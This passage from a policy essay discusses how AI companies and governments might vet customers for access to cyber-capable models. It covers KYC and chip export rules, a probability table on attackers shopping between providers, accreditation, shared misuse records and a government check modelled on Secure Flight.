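The proposal seems to have stalled. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists it as not enacted in the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, though the entry relies on a copy from March 2025. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded one of the two executive orders behind the proposal.

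The government has since made some chip sales conditional on customer checks. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) lets exporters sell certain chips to China only if the recipient runs "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Morgan Lewis (2026), another law firm, says the administration applies such requirements case by case.

A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies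 from avoiding limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in a third country. To comply, data centre operators will need to know who ultimately owns their large customers, the question that Anthropic's application instructions leave out.

These rules could hinder a foreign attacker who wants to rent computers to run a large open-weight model. They do not require AI companies to check who asks a finished model for an exploit. The 2024 proposal also would not have applied to American criminals, since it covered only foreign customers.

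The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but not to verify their customers. The accompanying code of practice mentions limiting access to vetted users as one possible safeguard. The UK also does not appear to have a general rule requiring developers to verify customers.

### The weakest provider

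Without a common rule, an attacker whom one company refuses can apply to the next. Suppose four companies offer equally capable models and each catches 90 percent of attackers. If the checks are independent and attackers keep applying until a company approves them, 34 percent will get access. If one of the companies catches only half of attackers, the figure rises to 64 percent.

The table compares this with arrangements in which the companies share decisions. A binding refusal is one that every other company must follow.

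| Arrangement | Attackers who get in somewhere | Legitimate applicants shut out everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate checks, each catching 90% | 34% | 0.01% |
| The same, but one catches only 50% | 64% | 0.01% |
| The same weak company, with binding refusals | 50% | 10% |
| One common check that catches 90% | 10% | 10% |
| One common check with an independent appeal | 19% | 1% |

Binding refusals help little because an attacker can apply first to the weakest company, which has no earlier refusal to follow, and be approved half the time. They also mean that a single mistake can exclude an honest applicant from every model. A common check is much better at stopping attackers, but it needs an appeal to keep the number of wrong refusals tolerable. The table assumes that the appeal has the same error rates as the check.

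The real differences would probably be smaller, because companies that look for the same evidence will make many of the same mistakes.

A company's weak screening of users matters little if its model is no better than those anyone can download. A common standard therefore needs to cover only the few companies with the strongest models. Anthropic already applies one standard across sellers of Claude by requiring customers who use it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft to apply to Anthropic for its trusted tiers.

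Foreign developers are harder to include. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said of the White House framework, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," referring to two Chinese families of open models. Airline passenger screening avoids this problem because every airline flying to, from or within the United States has to use Secure Flight.

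### Leaving the checks to companies

OpenAI has argued against central control, saying it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" (quoted in CyberScoop). A company knows what its newest model can do, can change its access requirements within days, and can compare an application with how the applicant has used its service. If one company is prejudiced against a certain kind of applicant, the others may not be.

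When each company screens its own users, a testing firm that uses three companies' models must pass three reviews. Its staff may also have to send passport images to each company, which gives thieves three places to steal them. Companies also have a commercial reason to approve large customers. OpenAI's position suits its own interests, since central vetting would take away its control over who can buy its most capable models, but that does not make its argument wrong.

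### An accrediting body

An independent body could examine a testing firm once and issue an approval that every AI company accepts. Anthropic already relies partly on outside assessments, since an established testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with an accreditation such as CREST.

A common accreditation would save firms time and could justify a more thorough review than any one company would pay for. But an attacker who fooled the accrediting body would pass the professional check at every company, so each company would still need its own identity checks and monitoring. Fees and long forms would fall hardest on small firms, and established firms might use their influence over the body to keep newcomers out. If several bodies competed for applicants' fees, attackers would choose the most lenient one, just as they would otherwise choose the provider with the weakest screening.

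The closest proposal so far is about early access to models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. AI companies could use similar criteria for their own access tiers.

The proposal would also have federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently. At present the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. The centres do not depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. If user accreditation were separated in the same way, an assessor would examine the evidence and someone else would grant access.

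### Sharing refusals and removals

Companies could instead keep their own checks and warn each other about particular applicants. American banks already do something similar under the Patriot Act of 2001, which lets them share information about customers they suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing and protects them from lawsuits for doing so.

Sharing every refusal would be a mistake. Most refused applicants are legitimate, and may have been refused because of a missing certificate or a software fault like the one at OpenAI. A list of refused applicants would damage careers and, if stolen, reveal who works in offensive security. Competitors that jointly refused a customer might also face claims of breaking competition law.

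A record limited to proven deception and confirmed misuse would avoid much of this harm. It would list people who had, for example, forged a certificate or used an approved account to attack someone. Other companies could treat an entry as a reason to look more closely, and the person listed could see and contest it. The record would help most against attackers who are removed from one trusted tier and then apply for another, because the company that removed them would already have real evidence against them.

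In June, Anthropic promised to notify government officials of significant misuse patterns and to give them its threat reports before publication. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Neither commitment covers a list of refused applicants, but they suggest that competitors can agree on narrower security matters.

### Government vetting

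A government could search criminal and intelligence records that companies cannot see. Lying to a federal agency is also a crime, which might deter some applicants from giving false information.

But the government would then hold a register of people who do offensive security work. Some of them investigate spyware that governments use, and might prefer using a weaker model to seeking an official's approval. If officials choose trusted partners without publishing their criteria, nobody can check for favouritism. Being chosen is a commercial advantage, because a bank that gets a new model early can repair its systems before its rivals do.

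AI companies also compete for influence over the rules. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish its framework. Large companies had read it in a preview that mostly excluded open-source developers.

The Trump administration has supported government selection in practice, through the June exemptions and the trusted-partner clause. Anthropic wants binding rules that apply equally to all developers of advanced models, but its proposals are more about releasing models than vetting users. Some European lawmakers saw the June controls as proof that Washington had a "kill switch" for technology Europe relied on.

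The government could play a narrower role, modeled on Secure Flight. For each applicant to a tier such as Daybreak Red, the company could send a name, date of birth and passport number to an agency, which would reply only whether it had found a match. The company would still judge the professional evidence and make the decision. Because names on lists can be wrong, a match should lead to a closer review, and the government would need to offer a way to correct errors. The query would identify only people the government already suspects, so it could not replace the other checks.

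An American agency may know little about a penetration tester in Lisbon. Other governments could vouch for their own professionals, and Anthropic already accepts one such judgement, since its list of accreditations includes CHECK, a scheme run by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.
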